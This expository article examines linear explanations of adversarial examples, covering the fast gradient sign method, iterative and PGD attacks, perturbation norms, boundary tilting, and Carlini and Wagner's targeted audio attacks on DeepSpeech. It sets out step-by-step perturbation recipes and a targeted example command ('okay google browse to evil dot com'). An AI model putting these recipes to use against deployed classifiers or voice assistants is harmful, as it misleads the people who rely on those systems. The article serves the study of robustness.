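# Linear explanations of adversarial examples, and how far they carry over from image classifiers to speech recognition

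## Adversarial examples in images and in speech

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, while a person would notice little or no difference. The input can be a photograph, a sound recording or an email. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes changes that a human observer does not notice at all but that still cause the classifier to make a mistake. The change is called the perturbation and is written δ. The attacker starts with an ordinary input x and feeds the model x + δ.

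The idea of adversarial examples is older than modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards body, traces it to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li, and then to 2004, when two groups showed that adversarial examples exist for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio's group independently worked out how to find such inputs with gradients, and research grew quickly from there. According to NIST, designing models that resist these attacks and stay accurate is still an open problem. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, surveyed the proposed explanations for why the attacks work and found none that the field fully accepts.

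### The loss and its input gradient

An image classifier takes in a long list of numbers (the colour values of the pixels) and outputs a probability for each possible label. Training it requires a single number, called the loss, that measures how bad those probabilities are for a given image. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

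In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda to attack GoogLeNet, an image network from Google. The network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although both pictures show the same panda to the eye (KDnuggets, *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks*, 2019). The loss on the original is −ln 0.577, or about 0.55. The altered copy leaves at most 0.7% for "panda", so its loss is at least −ln 0.007, or about 4.96.

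Finding that copy takes the same calculus as training. Write the loss as J(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the model's weights, x for the input and y for the correct label. In training, the developer holds the image fixed, differentiates J with respect to the weights, and changes the weights to reduce the loss. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and differentiates J with respect to the input. The resulting list of derivatives, one for each input value, is the input gradient, ∇ₓJ. If the derivative for some pixel value is 3, then raising that value by 0.004 should raise the loss by about 0.012. Backpropagation, the algorithm that makes training practical, computes all of these derivatives in one backward pass through the network.

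The word "should" in that example is needed because a derivative gives the slope at only one point. If the input moves far enough from x, the slope may change, and then the prediction is wrong. A model's local linearity is how well the slope at x predicts the loss over the whole range of changes that an attacker may make. Most of the disagreement about images and speech is about this property.

The same method can be applied to a speech recogniser, which also has a loss, though it scores a whole transcript instead of a single label. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns recordings into text, and differentiated its loss with respect to the raw waveform. Their audio has 16,000 samples a second, so the input gradient has 16,000 entries for every second of sound.

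An attacker needs the model's architecture and weights to compute an input gradient exactly, and having them is called white-box access. NIST defines the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Carlini and Wagner assume complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, which is enough to compute the gradient. An attacker with black-box access can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. They can, for example, estimate the gradient from many queries, or make the adversarial example on their own model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target model.

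White-box access is often an unrealistic assumption for someone defending a real product, but NIST studies it because it tests a system against the worst case. It also helps in studying why models fail, because if an attack with the exact gradient does not work, a poor estimate of the gradient cannot be the reason. Carlini and Wagner fed their files straight to the recogniser. Their examples stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded, so the 2018 results apply only to audio given directly to the model.

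### Any wrong answer, or a chosen one

An untargeted attack on a model f succeeds if f(x + δ) is any wrong output. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses an output t in advance, and the attack succeeds only if f(x + δ) = t.

The panda example is an untargeted attack. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixels to raise the loss on the correct label, and the new prediction happened to be "gibbon". To target "gibbon", they would have had to lower the loss on that label instead.

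In speech, Carlini and Wagner tried to make the recognizer output sentences they had chosen. They counted an attack as a success only if the transcript matched the chosen sentence exactly, with no misspellings or extra characters. Carlini's web page for the paper, *Audio Adversarial Examples*, has a pair of recordings that sound almost alike. DeepSpeech transcribes one as "without the dataset the article is useless" and the other as "okay google browse to evil dot com".

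The difference in difficulty between untargeted and targeted attacks is much larger in speech than in image classification. An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so even a targeted attack only has to make one particular label score highest. A recogniser like DeepSpeech outputs a probability distribution over characters 50 times a second, and the number of possible transcripts grows exponentially with the length of the clip. An untargeted attack succeeds if it gets a single letter wrong. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a recording of "test sentence" that is transcribed as "test sentense", which, as they remark, is of little use to an adversary. A targeted attack has to get every character of a new sentence right. A claim that an attack works on speech is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which goal the attacker had.

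### Measuring the perturbation and the error

"Slightly" needs a number. No formula captures what a human eye can see, and so, as Machado and colleagues explain, researchers fall back on simple distances between the original and the altered image. The one that matters most here is the max norm, the largest change to any single input value:

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

If three pixels with grey values 120, 64 and 200, on a scale from 0 to 255, change to 122, 63 and 200, the perturbation is (2, −1, 0) and its max norm is 2. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same change has a max norm of 2/255, about 0.008. The attacker's limit on the max norm is written ε. With a limit of 2 grey levels, the attacker may change every pixel by 2, because the max norm doesn't depend on how many pixels change.

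Goodfellow and colleagues justify measuring a perturbation by its largest change to any one pixel. An ordinary digital image stores 8 bits per value and discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. They argue that if no pixel changes by more than the storage format would discard, a sensible classifier should give the same answer, however many pixels change. Their panda example meets this standard. It uses ε = 0.007, which they equate with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixels to its own scale.

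The same researchers set a looser limit for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They allowed ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 grey levels out of 255, which is a change anyone can see. They justify it on the grounds that the digits are nearly pure black and white and that people still read them easily. That is reasonable for digits, but the term "adversarial example" then includes visible changes that leave an image easy to recognise as well as invisible ones, and a value of ε means little without the data set and the scale.

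For audio, Carlini and Wagner kept the max norm but expressed it relative to the loudness of the clip, in decibels (dB):

dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(max|δᵢ| / max|xᵢ|)

The perturbation is quieter than the speech, so the result is negative, and more negative means quieter. Each step of 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude. (Carlini's web page drops the minus sign and labels its samples 50, 35 and 20 dB; there the larger number is the quieter perturbation.)

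The other common measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares average power instead of peaks. It is 10 · log₁₀ of the mean square of the signal divided by the mean square of the perturbation, so for a given signal, a higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. For example, suppose a four-sample clip has signal (1000, −2000, 2000, −1000) and perturbation (50, −50, 50, −50). The peaks are 2000 and 50, so the relative distortion is 20 · log₁₀(0.025), or about −32 dB. The mean squares are 2,500,000 and 2,500, a ratio of 1000, so the SNR is 30 dB.

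The two figures are close here apart from the sign, but they can differ. If the signal is instead a single click, (2000, 0, 0, 0), and the perturbation stays the same, the peaks do not change, so the relative distortion is still −32 dB, but the SNR drops to 26 dB. A listener would probably notice the hiss in the three silent samples. Neither measure tracks hearing well, and a peak measure understates how audible a perturbation is in any recording with one loud moment. Carlini and Wagner concede that their peak measure "may not be a perfect measure of distortion" and invite readers to listen for themselves. They compare −31 dB to roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. At that level, the peak of the perturbation is about a thirty-fifth of the peak of the speech.

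Errors are easier to count, at least for images. The error rate is the share of inputs that the model labels wrongly. Researchers often also report the model's average confidence in its wrong answers, because a user gets no warning of an error made at 99% confidence.

The usual measure of error in a transcript is the word error rate (WER), the number of words substituted, inserted or deleted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the correct transcript is "test sentence", the output "test sentense" has one substitution in two words, a WER of 50%. The output "the best sand tents" has two substitutions and two insertions, a WER of 200%. WER can exceed 100% because there is no limit on the number of inserted words.

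WER suits untargeted attacks but can mislead about targeted ones. Carlini's "okay google" recording replaces all seven words of the original with seven others, so its WER is 100%. A recogniser that output nothing would also score 100%, from seven deletions. Because WER can be the same whether the attacker gets the chosen command or the recogniser fails to transcribe anything, targeted attacks have to be judged by comparing the transcript with the target.

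### The puzzle in 2013 and 2014

Szegedy and six co-authors, including Goodfellow, coined the term "adversarial examples". They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to search for the smallest perturbation (by Euclidean length) that would push an image into a chosen wrong class. This targeted method was slow but reliable. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the altered images looked the same as the originals.

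Other networks often misclassified the same altered images, although nobody had designed the images to fool them. This happened even when the networks had a different architecture or had learned from a different subset of the training data. The errors were puzzling because a defect in one network could not explain them.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues listed the existing explanations, which they called speculative. The main one was that deep networks are extremely nonlinear. A deep network stacks many nonlinear steps, so in principle its output can change sharply between two neighbouring points, and it could be right on every training image but wrong on images almost identical to them. Some added that developers had not used enough regularisation or averaged enough models to keep their networks from fitting accidents of the training data.

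*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) describes the best-known picture, in which Szegedy's group viewed adversarial examples as pockets in the space of possible inputs that ordinary data is very unlikely to hit. The analogy is with the rational numbers. Every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, yet a real number picked at random from an interval is rational with probability zero. Similarly, every photograph could have an adversarial example close to it even if no test set ever contained one. This explains how a network can score well on fresh test images and withstand a little random noise, yet still fail when somebody searches for an input that fools it.

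But the pocket explanation describes adversarial examples more than it explains them. Barati and colleagues relay the criticism that it doesn't say why a classifier should have such pockets. It also doesn't easily account for the mistakes that different networks share. If the pockets are accidents of one network's training, an image that falls into a pocket of one network has no particular reason to fall into a pocket of another. Goodfellow and colleagues add that when several models misclassify the same altered image, they often agree on the wrong label, which would be strange if the pockets were independent accidents. Overfitting has the same problem as an explanation, since networks that have fitted the quirks of different training sets should make different mistakes.

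The 2013 findings also showed that shallow softmax regression, which only takes weighted sums of the pixels and converts them into probabilities, was vulnerable. The spam filters of 2004 were not deep either. Extreme nonlinearity is therefore not necessary for the effect, although deep networks may still fail for a different reason than shallow ones.

Goodfellow and colleagues claimed in 2014 that adversarial examples arise primarily because neural networks behave too linearly in high-dimensional spaces, the opposite of the prevailing explanation. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner claimed that "linearity does not hold on the audio domain", based on what they called preliminary evidence from DeepSpeech.

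## Why a linear model with many inputs is easy to fool

Goodfellow and colleagues begin their argument with a classifier that has no hidden layers at all. A linear model multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant b:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The sign of the score determines which of two classes the model predicts. The claim about deep networks depends on how this sum behaves when n is large.

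### Many small changes that add up

If an attacker changes x to x + δ, the score changes by w·δ = w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ, whatever x was. The max norm lets each δᵢ take any value between −ε and ε, independently of the others, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. Where a weight is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|wᵢ|. The best perturbation is therefore δ = ε sign(w), and it raises the score by

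w·δ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the mean absolute weight. To lower the score by the same amount, the attacker reverses every sign.

The rise in the score is proportional to n, even though the limit ε doesn't depend on n. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography" (steganography is hiding a message inside a picture). A faint pattern that matches the signs of the weights can outweigh much stronger signals in the same image.

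For a digit image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with m = 0.05 and ε = 0.25, each pixel moves the score by 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, and together they move it by 9.8. If the original score was 5, the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), gives the correct class a probability of 99.3%. The attack lowers the score to −4.8 and the probability to 0.8%. An ε of 0.13 would have been enough to push the score below zero.

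### Why random noise is a poor test

Now let a coin toss decide whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.25. Every pixel still moves the score by 0.0125, but about half of them move it up and half move it down, and the changes mostly cancel. If the weights are all of equal size, the total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.0125 × √784 = 0.35. The aligned perturbation is 28 times as strong, and in general the ratio is √n. (If the weights differ in size the ratio is somewhat smaller. For weights drawn from a bell curve it is about 0.8√n, or 22 here.)

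Random noise would have to land more than 14 standard deviations from its mean to flip the digit with a score of 5, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴. A tester could try a million noisy copies, see no errors, and wrongly conclude that the model tolerates changes of 0.25 per pixel, when an attacker needs only about half of that. The difference between the aligned perturbation and random noise also grows with the size of the input. At 40,000 pixels, the aligned perturbation is 200 times as strong as the noise.

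Goodfellow and colleagues note that the expected dot product of zero-mean noise with any fixed vector is zero. Often the noise even lowers the loss. A noise test measures how a model performs at typical points within the max-norm limit, but the damage to a linear model is greatest at one corner, which random sampling will practically never find.

### Threes and sevens

The accompanying experiment uses logistic regression, a linear model whose score passes through the logistic function, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. With labels y = 1 and y = −1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b))). Its derivative with respect to x is −yw times a positive number, so the sign of the input gradient is −y sign(w) at every point. The fast gradient sign method changes each pixel by ε in the direction of that sign. For this model, no other perturbation that changes each pixel by at most ε increases the loss more,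 whereas on a deep network the method only approximates the worst perturbation.

The model got 1.6% of the clean test digits wrong. At ε = 0.25 it got 99% wrong.

The step lowers the score in favour of the correct class by exactly ε times the sum of absolute weights. So for about 99% of the test digits, that score must have been smaller than a quarter of the sum. The attack adds the same pattern to every digit of one class and subtracts it from every digit of the other, so it does not depend on finding tiny, scattered pockets of misclassified inputs.

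The 99% error rate depends heavily on which weights training finds, not only on having 784 inputs. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) repeated the experiment, starting with weights equal to the average 3 minus the average 7 and training with L2 weight decay, a penalty on large weights. At the same ε, their model's error was 59%, though its error on unaltered images rose to 4%. Some of the digits they altered within the same limit were ambiguous even to people, and a faint average 3 was visible in pictures of a 7. They rightly warn that one error rate at one value of ε is weak evidence of robustness, but their result is enough to show that the choice of weights matters.

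### The clean score grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object to the central step. The shift w·δ grows in proportion to n, but so does the original score w·x, if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. An attacker needs a shift large enough to overcome the original score, and the ratio of the shift to that score stays constant as n grows.

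The point is easier to see in terms of the smallest ε that brings the score to zero:

ε_min = |w·x + b| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) prove in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* that, for models without the constant b, an attack exists exactly when ε times the sum of absolute weights is at least |w·x|. If a norm other than the max norm limits the perturbation, a different norm of the weights replaces the sum. If we replace each pixel with four identical copies, give each copy the original weight, and quadruple b, the numerator and denominator of ε_min both quadruple, so ε_min does not change.

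Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, interpolating the new pixels and adding a little noise to both versions. They trained a linear classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), on each version, and both models had a 2.7% error rate. To make a model misclassify 99% of the digits, the perturbation needed a Euclidean length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, which is a typical change per pixel of 0.16 and 0.155 respectively. The attack was hardly any easier with 51 times as many inputs.

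They also built a problem on which a linear model has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. The SVM learns weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. At any resolution, an attacker who follows those weights to the boundary has to turn the right half mid-grey (ε = 0.5), and the result also looks halfway between the classes to a person.

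Barati and colleagues take these two results as refuting both predictions of the linear view, that every linear classifier is vulnerable and that the problem worsens with dimension. They are right if the linear view implies those predictions, but Goodfellow and colleagues are inconsistent about whether it does. In one place they write that a linear model "can have" adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, which is compatible with both results. The results do contradict their claim elsewhere that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples.

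### What more inputs make possible

One reply is that it matters what kind of inputs are added. Enlarging a digit adds pixels but no new information. Suppose instead that each input is a separate weak clue that averages +0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other, and varies independently around that average with a standard deviation of 0.3. If a model weights all n clues equally, the difference between the classes grows in proportion to n, while the random variation grows only as √n. The model makes about 25% errors with 100 clues and practically none with 10,000.

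But ε_min for a typical input is 0.02 in both cases. An attacker who moves each clue by 0.04, a small fraction of its normal variation, makes the nearly perfect classifier wrong nearly every time. The extra inputs let the model become accurate using clues that were all too weak to withstand the attack, without making any single clue more fragile. Tanay and Griffin's ratio is constant here too, so their algebra holds, but it leaves out that a model with few inputs could not have been accurate using such weak clues.

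Vilucchio and colleagues make a similar point with a stricter definition of an attack. They assume a second set of weights that determines the true class, and count a perturbation as "consistent" only if it leaves the true score unchanged, which excludes attacks that really turn a 3 into a 7. For Gaussian inputs that vary equally in all directions, and weights that are not concentrated on a few inputs, a max-norm perturbation starts to matter when it is about √n times smaller than a typical input value. Such attacks disappear only when the model's weights point in exactly the true direction, as they do in the black-and-white problem. Real photographs are far from these assumptions because their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but the same analysis covers some of that difference. Attacks become less likely as the variation in the data concentrates in fewer directions. A model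 is more vulnerable if it puts its superfluous weight on directions in which the data hardly vary.

Tanay and Griffin had reached that last conclusion geometrically in 2016, under the name of boundary tilting. If the data barely vary along some direction, a model can put a large weight on that direction with little effect on its scores or accuracy on real data. But an attacker isn't restricted to real data and can change the score by moving the input along that direction. In one of their calculations, the variance along the direction is a millionth of the variance across it. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle then changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data.

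Regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights, controls how far the boundary tilts. Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on the 3s and 7s at seven strengths of regularisation and compared each with a classifier that picks the nearer class average. The angle between the two classifiers' boundaries was about 5% of a right angle with the strongest regularisation and 92% with weak regularisation. As the angle grew, adversarial examples moved closer to the original images. Accuracy on new digits was highest at intermediate strengths of regularisation.

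They present all this as an alternative to the linear explanation, but they refute only the idea that linearity and dimension are enough by themselves to make a model fragile. A linear model with 784 inputs can evidently be as fragile as one likes, although they argue that linear models on MNIST, unlike GoogLeNet, suffer only from large, visible perturbations. When they corrupted 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem and trained without regularisation, the linear model became vulnerable to barely perceptible noise of the kind that fools GoogLeNet. When they rescaled the MNIST data so that every direction varied equally, the SVM made 1.5% errors on normal digits, and a perturbation of length about 10⁻¹⁸ could change its answer, though in that case random noise could too.

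### How gradients grow with image size

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) examines whether ordinary training methods produce fragile weights by looking at how developers choose a network's starting weights. For a small step, a max-norm attack can raise the loss by at most about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient, which takes the place of w. Developers normally draw a neuron's starting weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, because otherwise signals would explode or die out from layer to layer. The mean absolute weight m therefore shrinks as 1/√n, and εmn grows only as √n. It would grow in proportion to n, as Goodfellow and colleagues had it, if m stayed fixed.

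For a single neuron with normally distributed weights of variance 1/n and ε = 0.25, the largest shift is about 5.6 at 784 inputs and about 40 at 40,000. The clean score stays roughly the same size because the 1/n variance offsets the growing number of inputs. Tanay and Griffin's constant ratio therefore fails for a network with random weights. Those weights are unrelated to the data, so the terms of w·x cancel much as random noise does.

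Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √n growth for a wide class of deep networks. Their proof needs several assumptions:

- The network consists of layers of ReLUs (units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero), and each ReLU zeroes half of its inputs independently of the weights.
- The weights have mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the neuron's number of inputs. They are independent between layers and uncorrelated within a neuron.
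- Every input value connects to the output through the same pattern of layer sizes. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, satisfy this except near the edges of the picture.

The derivative of an output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths through the network from that pixel to that output. Under these assumptions, the number of paths and the variance of the weights along them cancel almost completely in every architecture the theorems cover. For an image with n pixels, each derivative then has a variance of 1/n and a typical size of 1/√n, so the sizes of all n derivatives add up to about √n. The theorems do not cover residual networks, which contain shortcuts around layers. More seriously, the assumptions hold only before training, as the paper acknowledges.

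The evidence for trained networks is experimental. The researchers took the 32 × 32 photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class collection, and enlarged them to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels. They then trained convolutional networks with equal numbers of parameters on each size. Accuracy on clean images was the same at every size, but the sum of absolute derivatives grew as √n, and so did the damage from an attack limited to 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one grey level. The results depended on size in much the same way for a set of real high-resolution photographs, which the researchers shrank instead of enlarging.

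Tanay and Griffin found that enlarging images did not change how easy they were to attack, while Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that it made attacks easier. The weights probably explain the difference. Suppose a pixel has two identical copies, with random starting weights of 0.03 and −0.01. On real images the copies always agree, so the score depends only on the sum of the weights, 0.02. An attacker can move the copies in opposite directions, which changes the score by 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04 for each unit of movement. Because the copies have identical inputs, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the initial difference between them survives training. A penalty on large weights, which Tanay and Griffin's SVM had, removes that difference. Neither group ran the other's experiment, and a convolutional network is more complicated than two weights, but this explanation is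 consistent with another finding of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. When they trained their networks on increasingly strong adversarial examples, the growth in vulnerability with image size became weaker and finally broke down, at first with almost no loss of accuracy.

### The condition the argument needs

For a linear model, the requirement is that for most inputs

|w·x + b| < ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

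The right-hand side is large when many inputs have appreciable weights. A model that puts nearly all its weight on ten pixels behaves like a model with ten inputs, however large the picture. The left-hand side stays comparatively small when the evidence per input is weaker than ε. This can happen because the data offer only weak clues or because much of the weight lies in directions where real data hardly vary. Random starting weights and light regularisation tend to leave weight in those directions, and more inputs leave more room for both causes. But n alone does not determine how easy a model is to fool, so having 16,000 samples in a second of audio, compared with 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, does not make speech about twenty times as easy to attack.

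For a deep network, the input gradient takes the place of w. Unlike w, the gradient can change along the step, so the argument also requires the network to be nearly linear over the step.

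## The fast gradient sign method on deep image networks

Goodfellow and colleagues derived their attack on deep networks by treating the loss as if it were linear near the input x.

### From the tangent plane to the attack

For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)·δ

This first-order expansion replaces the curved surface of the loss with its tangent plane at x. The first term on the right does not depend on δ. The second has the same form as w·δ in a linear model, so the best perturbation under the max norm again follows the signs:

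δ = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

and the tangent plane predicts that the loss will rise by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. For a three-pixel image with the gradient (3, −0.5, 0.02) and ε = 0.01, the perturbation is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01) and the predicted rise is 0.01 × 3.52, or about 0.035. The third pixel adds almost nothing to the loss but moves as far as the first, because moving it costs nothing under the max norm. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, describe a variant for a limit on Euclidean length. It follows the gradient itself, so the third pixel would hardly move.

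The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes three operations:

1. Run the image through the network (the forward pass) and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Run backpropagation once (the backward pass) to get the derivative of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Add ε to each pixel value with a positive derivative, subtract ε from each one with a negative derivative, and clip any result that falls outside the valid range.

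The attack needs one gradient computation per image, whereas the L-BFGS search of 2013 needed many. The fast gradient sign method is not guaranteed to fool the network, as Kurakin and colleagues point out in their paper on adversarial examples in the physical world.

For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen label t and steps downhill:

x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t))

This formula comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which suggests choosing the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. ImageNet has many similar classes, so an attack that accepts any wrong label may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another.

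### Networks designed to be easy to train

The derivation does not establish how far the tangent plane stays accurate. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to stay accurate because developers prefer units that respond linearly. They prefer these units because gradient descent makes little progress where a unit's response is flat, since the derivative there is close to zero.

A ReLU has a slope of either 0 or 1. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest. Both have responses made of straight pieces, so a network of these units is exactly linear in its input until some unit switches pieces. Older sigmoid units have an S-shaped response that is flat at both ends, and developers carefully tune sigmoid networks to keep the units mostly in the nearly straight middle.

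Goodfellow and colleagues also described LSTMs (long short-term memory units), which process sequences such as speech and text, as largely linear. An LSTM carries information from one time step to the next largely by addition, which helps keep gradients from vanishing over long sequences. "Linear" describes LSTMs less precisely, because they also contain gates that multiply signals together.

On this view, the linearity that makes networks trainable also makes them easy to attack. But designing a network to behave linearly does not determine how long its linear pieces are after training, or how many of them a step of size ε crosses.

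### The 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues reported these error rates under FGSM:

| Model | Data | ε | Error | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The maxout network on MNIST misclassified about 1% of unaltered digits. Under attack, its error rate rose to about 90%, the same as random guessing among ten digits, but it assigned very high confidence to its wrong answers.

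The values of ε are not comparable between the rows. On MNIST, ε is a fraction of the pixel range, but the researchers had preprocessed the CIFAR-10 images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The panda picture, at ε = 0.007, is the only 2014 result with an imperceptible change to a large photograph, and a single picture gives no error rate. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* later reported that FGSM produced an error rate of 63–69% on ImageNet for ε between 2 and 32 grey levels, compared with about 22% on clean images.

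Two further experiments tested rival explanations of adversarial examples. The first tested whether they come from the quirks of individual networks, in which case averaging several networks should remove them. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve maxout networks with different random starting weights and training orders, and FGSM still caused a 91.1% error rate at ε = 0.25. The second tested whether a model trained to represent the digits themselves, instead of only telling them apart, would recognise that an altered digit was unusual. The multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model of this kind, misclassified 0.88% of clean digits and 97.5% of altered ones.

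Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence for the linear explanation. Akhtar and Mian go too far when they write that FGSM substantiates this explanation, which they note is often called the "linearity hypothesis" in the literature. FGSM finds the worst permitted perturbation whenever every derivative keeps its sign over the whole allowed range, even if the derivatives change greatly in size. An attack can also succeed without finding the worst perturbation, and ε = 0.25 allows large perturbations on MNIST. High error rates are therefore compatible with a fair amount of curvature.

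### Tracing the scores along one line

More direct evidence comes from measuring a network's outputs along the line that the attack follows. Goodfellow and colleagues took one image of a 4 and a maxout network without adversarial training, and computed the sign of the input gradient once. They then added that pattern to the image at many strengths, from negative to positive ε, and plotted the network's ten class scores before the softmax layer turned them into probabilities.

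The scores were clearly piecewise linear in ε. The network classified the digit correctly only near the original image. Farther away in either direction, its wrong answers were stable over wide ranges of ε and became more extreme as ε grew in magnitude. If adversarial examples lay in tiny pockets, the errors should have appeared and disappeared along the line. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches, and used this to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models.

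The plot is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets, but it is weaker evidence for linearity than it looks. A maxout network computes only weighted sums and maxima before the softmax, so its scores are piecewise linear along any line. The plot supports linearity only to the extent that these pieces are long, and the paper judges their length by eye, for one digit and one small network.

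### A network that loses confidence

If linear behaviour causes the problem, a very nonlinear model should behave differently. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, in which the output for a class is

p(y = 1 | x) = exp((x − μ)ᵀβ(x − μ))

Here μ is a centre in the space of images, and β makes the exponent more negative as x moves away from μ, so the output is high only near the centre. Each class has its own output, so the outputs need not add up to 1 and all of them can be close to zero.

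At ε = 0.25, FGSM made the RBF network misclassify 55.4% of MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test digits. The maxout network had 97.6% confidence in its mistakes. The models differed in the same way on 10,000 images of random noise, where any class probability above 50% counted as an error. The maxout network erred on 98.35% of them and a linear softmax classifier on 59.8%, while the RBF network made no errors. An RBF unit's response dies out as the input moves away from the training data, whereas a linear unit's response keeps growing.

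This supports the claim that linear units make networks overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, but it is weaker evidence that RBF networks resist attack. The RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial examples, and that figure is only a minimum because FGSM is least reliable on models whose gradients change quickly. An attack that moved the digit towards the centre of a wrong class might cause more errors, and more confident ones. RBF networks also generalise poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models with quadratic units, every model that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high training error.

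### Many small steps

If the tangent plane is accurate only close to x, an attacker can take a short step, compute a new gradient there, and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this as the basic iterative method in their paper on the physical world:

x₀ = x,  xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y)))

The step size α in the experiments was one grey level. The clip function keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. For example, if a pixel starts at 100, ε is 8 and a step takes it to 109, the clip function returns it to 108. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For ε = 16 this gives 20 steps, enough for a pixel to change by the full ε.

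*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard form of the iterative attack. PGD differs mainly in starting from a random point within the allowed range. It then takes the same clipped steps, and the clipping is the "projection" in its name. An attacker can run PGD from several random points and keep the result with the highest loss. FGSM is the special case that takes a single step of size ε from x itself.

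Recomputing the gradient after each small step can keep an iterative attack from overshooting. Suppose that changing a single pixel by d adds 0.3d − 2d² to the loss. The slope at d = 0 is 0.3, so FGSM with ε = 0.25 moves the pixel up by 0.25, which lowers the loss by 0.05. An iterative attack with steps of 0.025 stops at d = 0.075, where the slope is zero, and raises the loss by about 0.011.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* compares the two approaches on Inception v3, an ordinarily trained ImageNet network. Both attacks in the table below target the least likely label, and the figures show the share of images the network still classified correctly. Without an attack, it classified about 78% correctly.

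| ε, in grey levels | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Repeated small steps | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

If the derivatives had kept their signs, each pixel would have moved in one direction until it reached its limit, and the two attacks would have produced the same images and the same accuracy. The accuracies are close at 2 grey levels but very far apart at 16, so many derivatives must have changed sign along the way. The first row also shows that the network is not linear, because accuracy rose slightly between 8 and 16 grey levels. In a linear classifier, the class scores change in proportion to ε, so an image that has lost its correct label cannot regain it at a larger ε.

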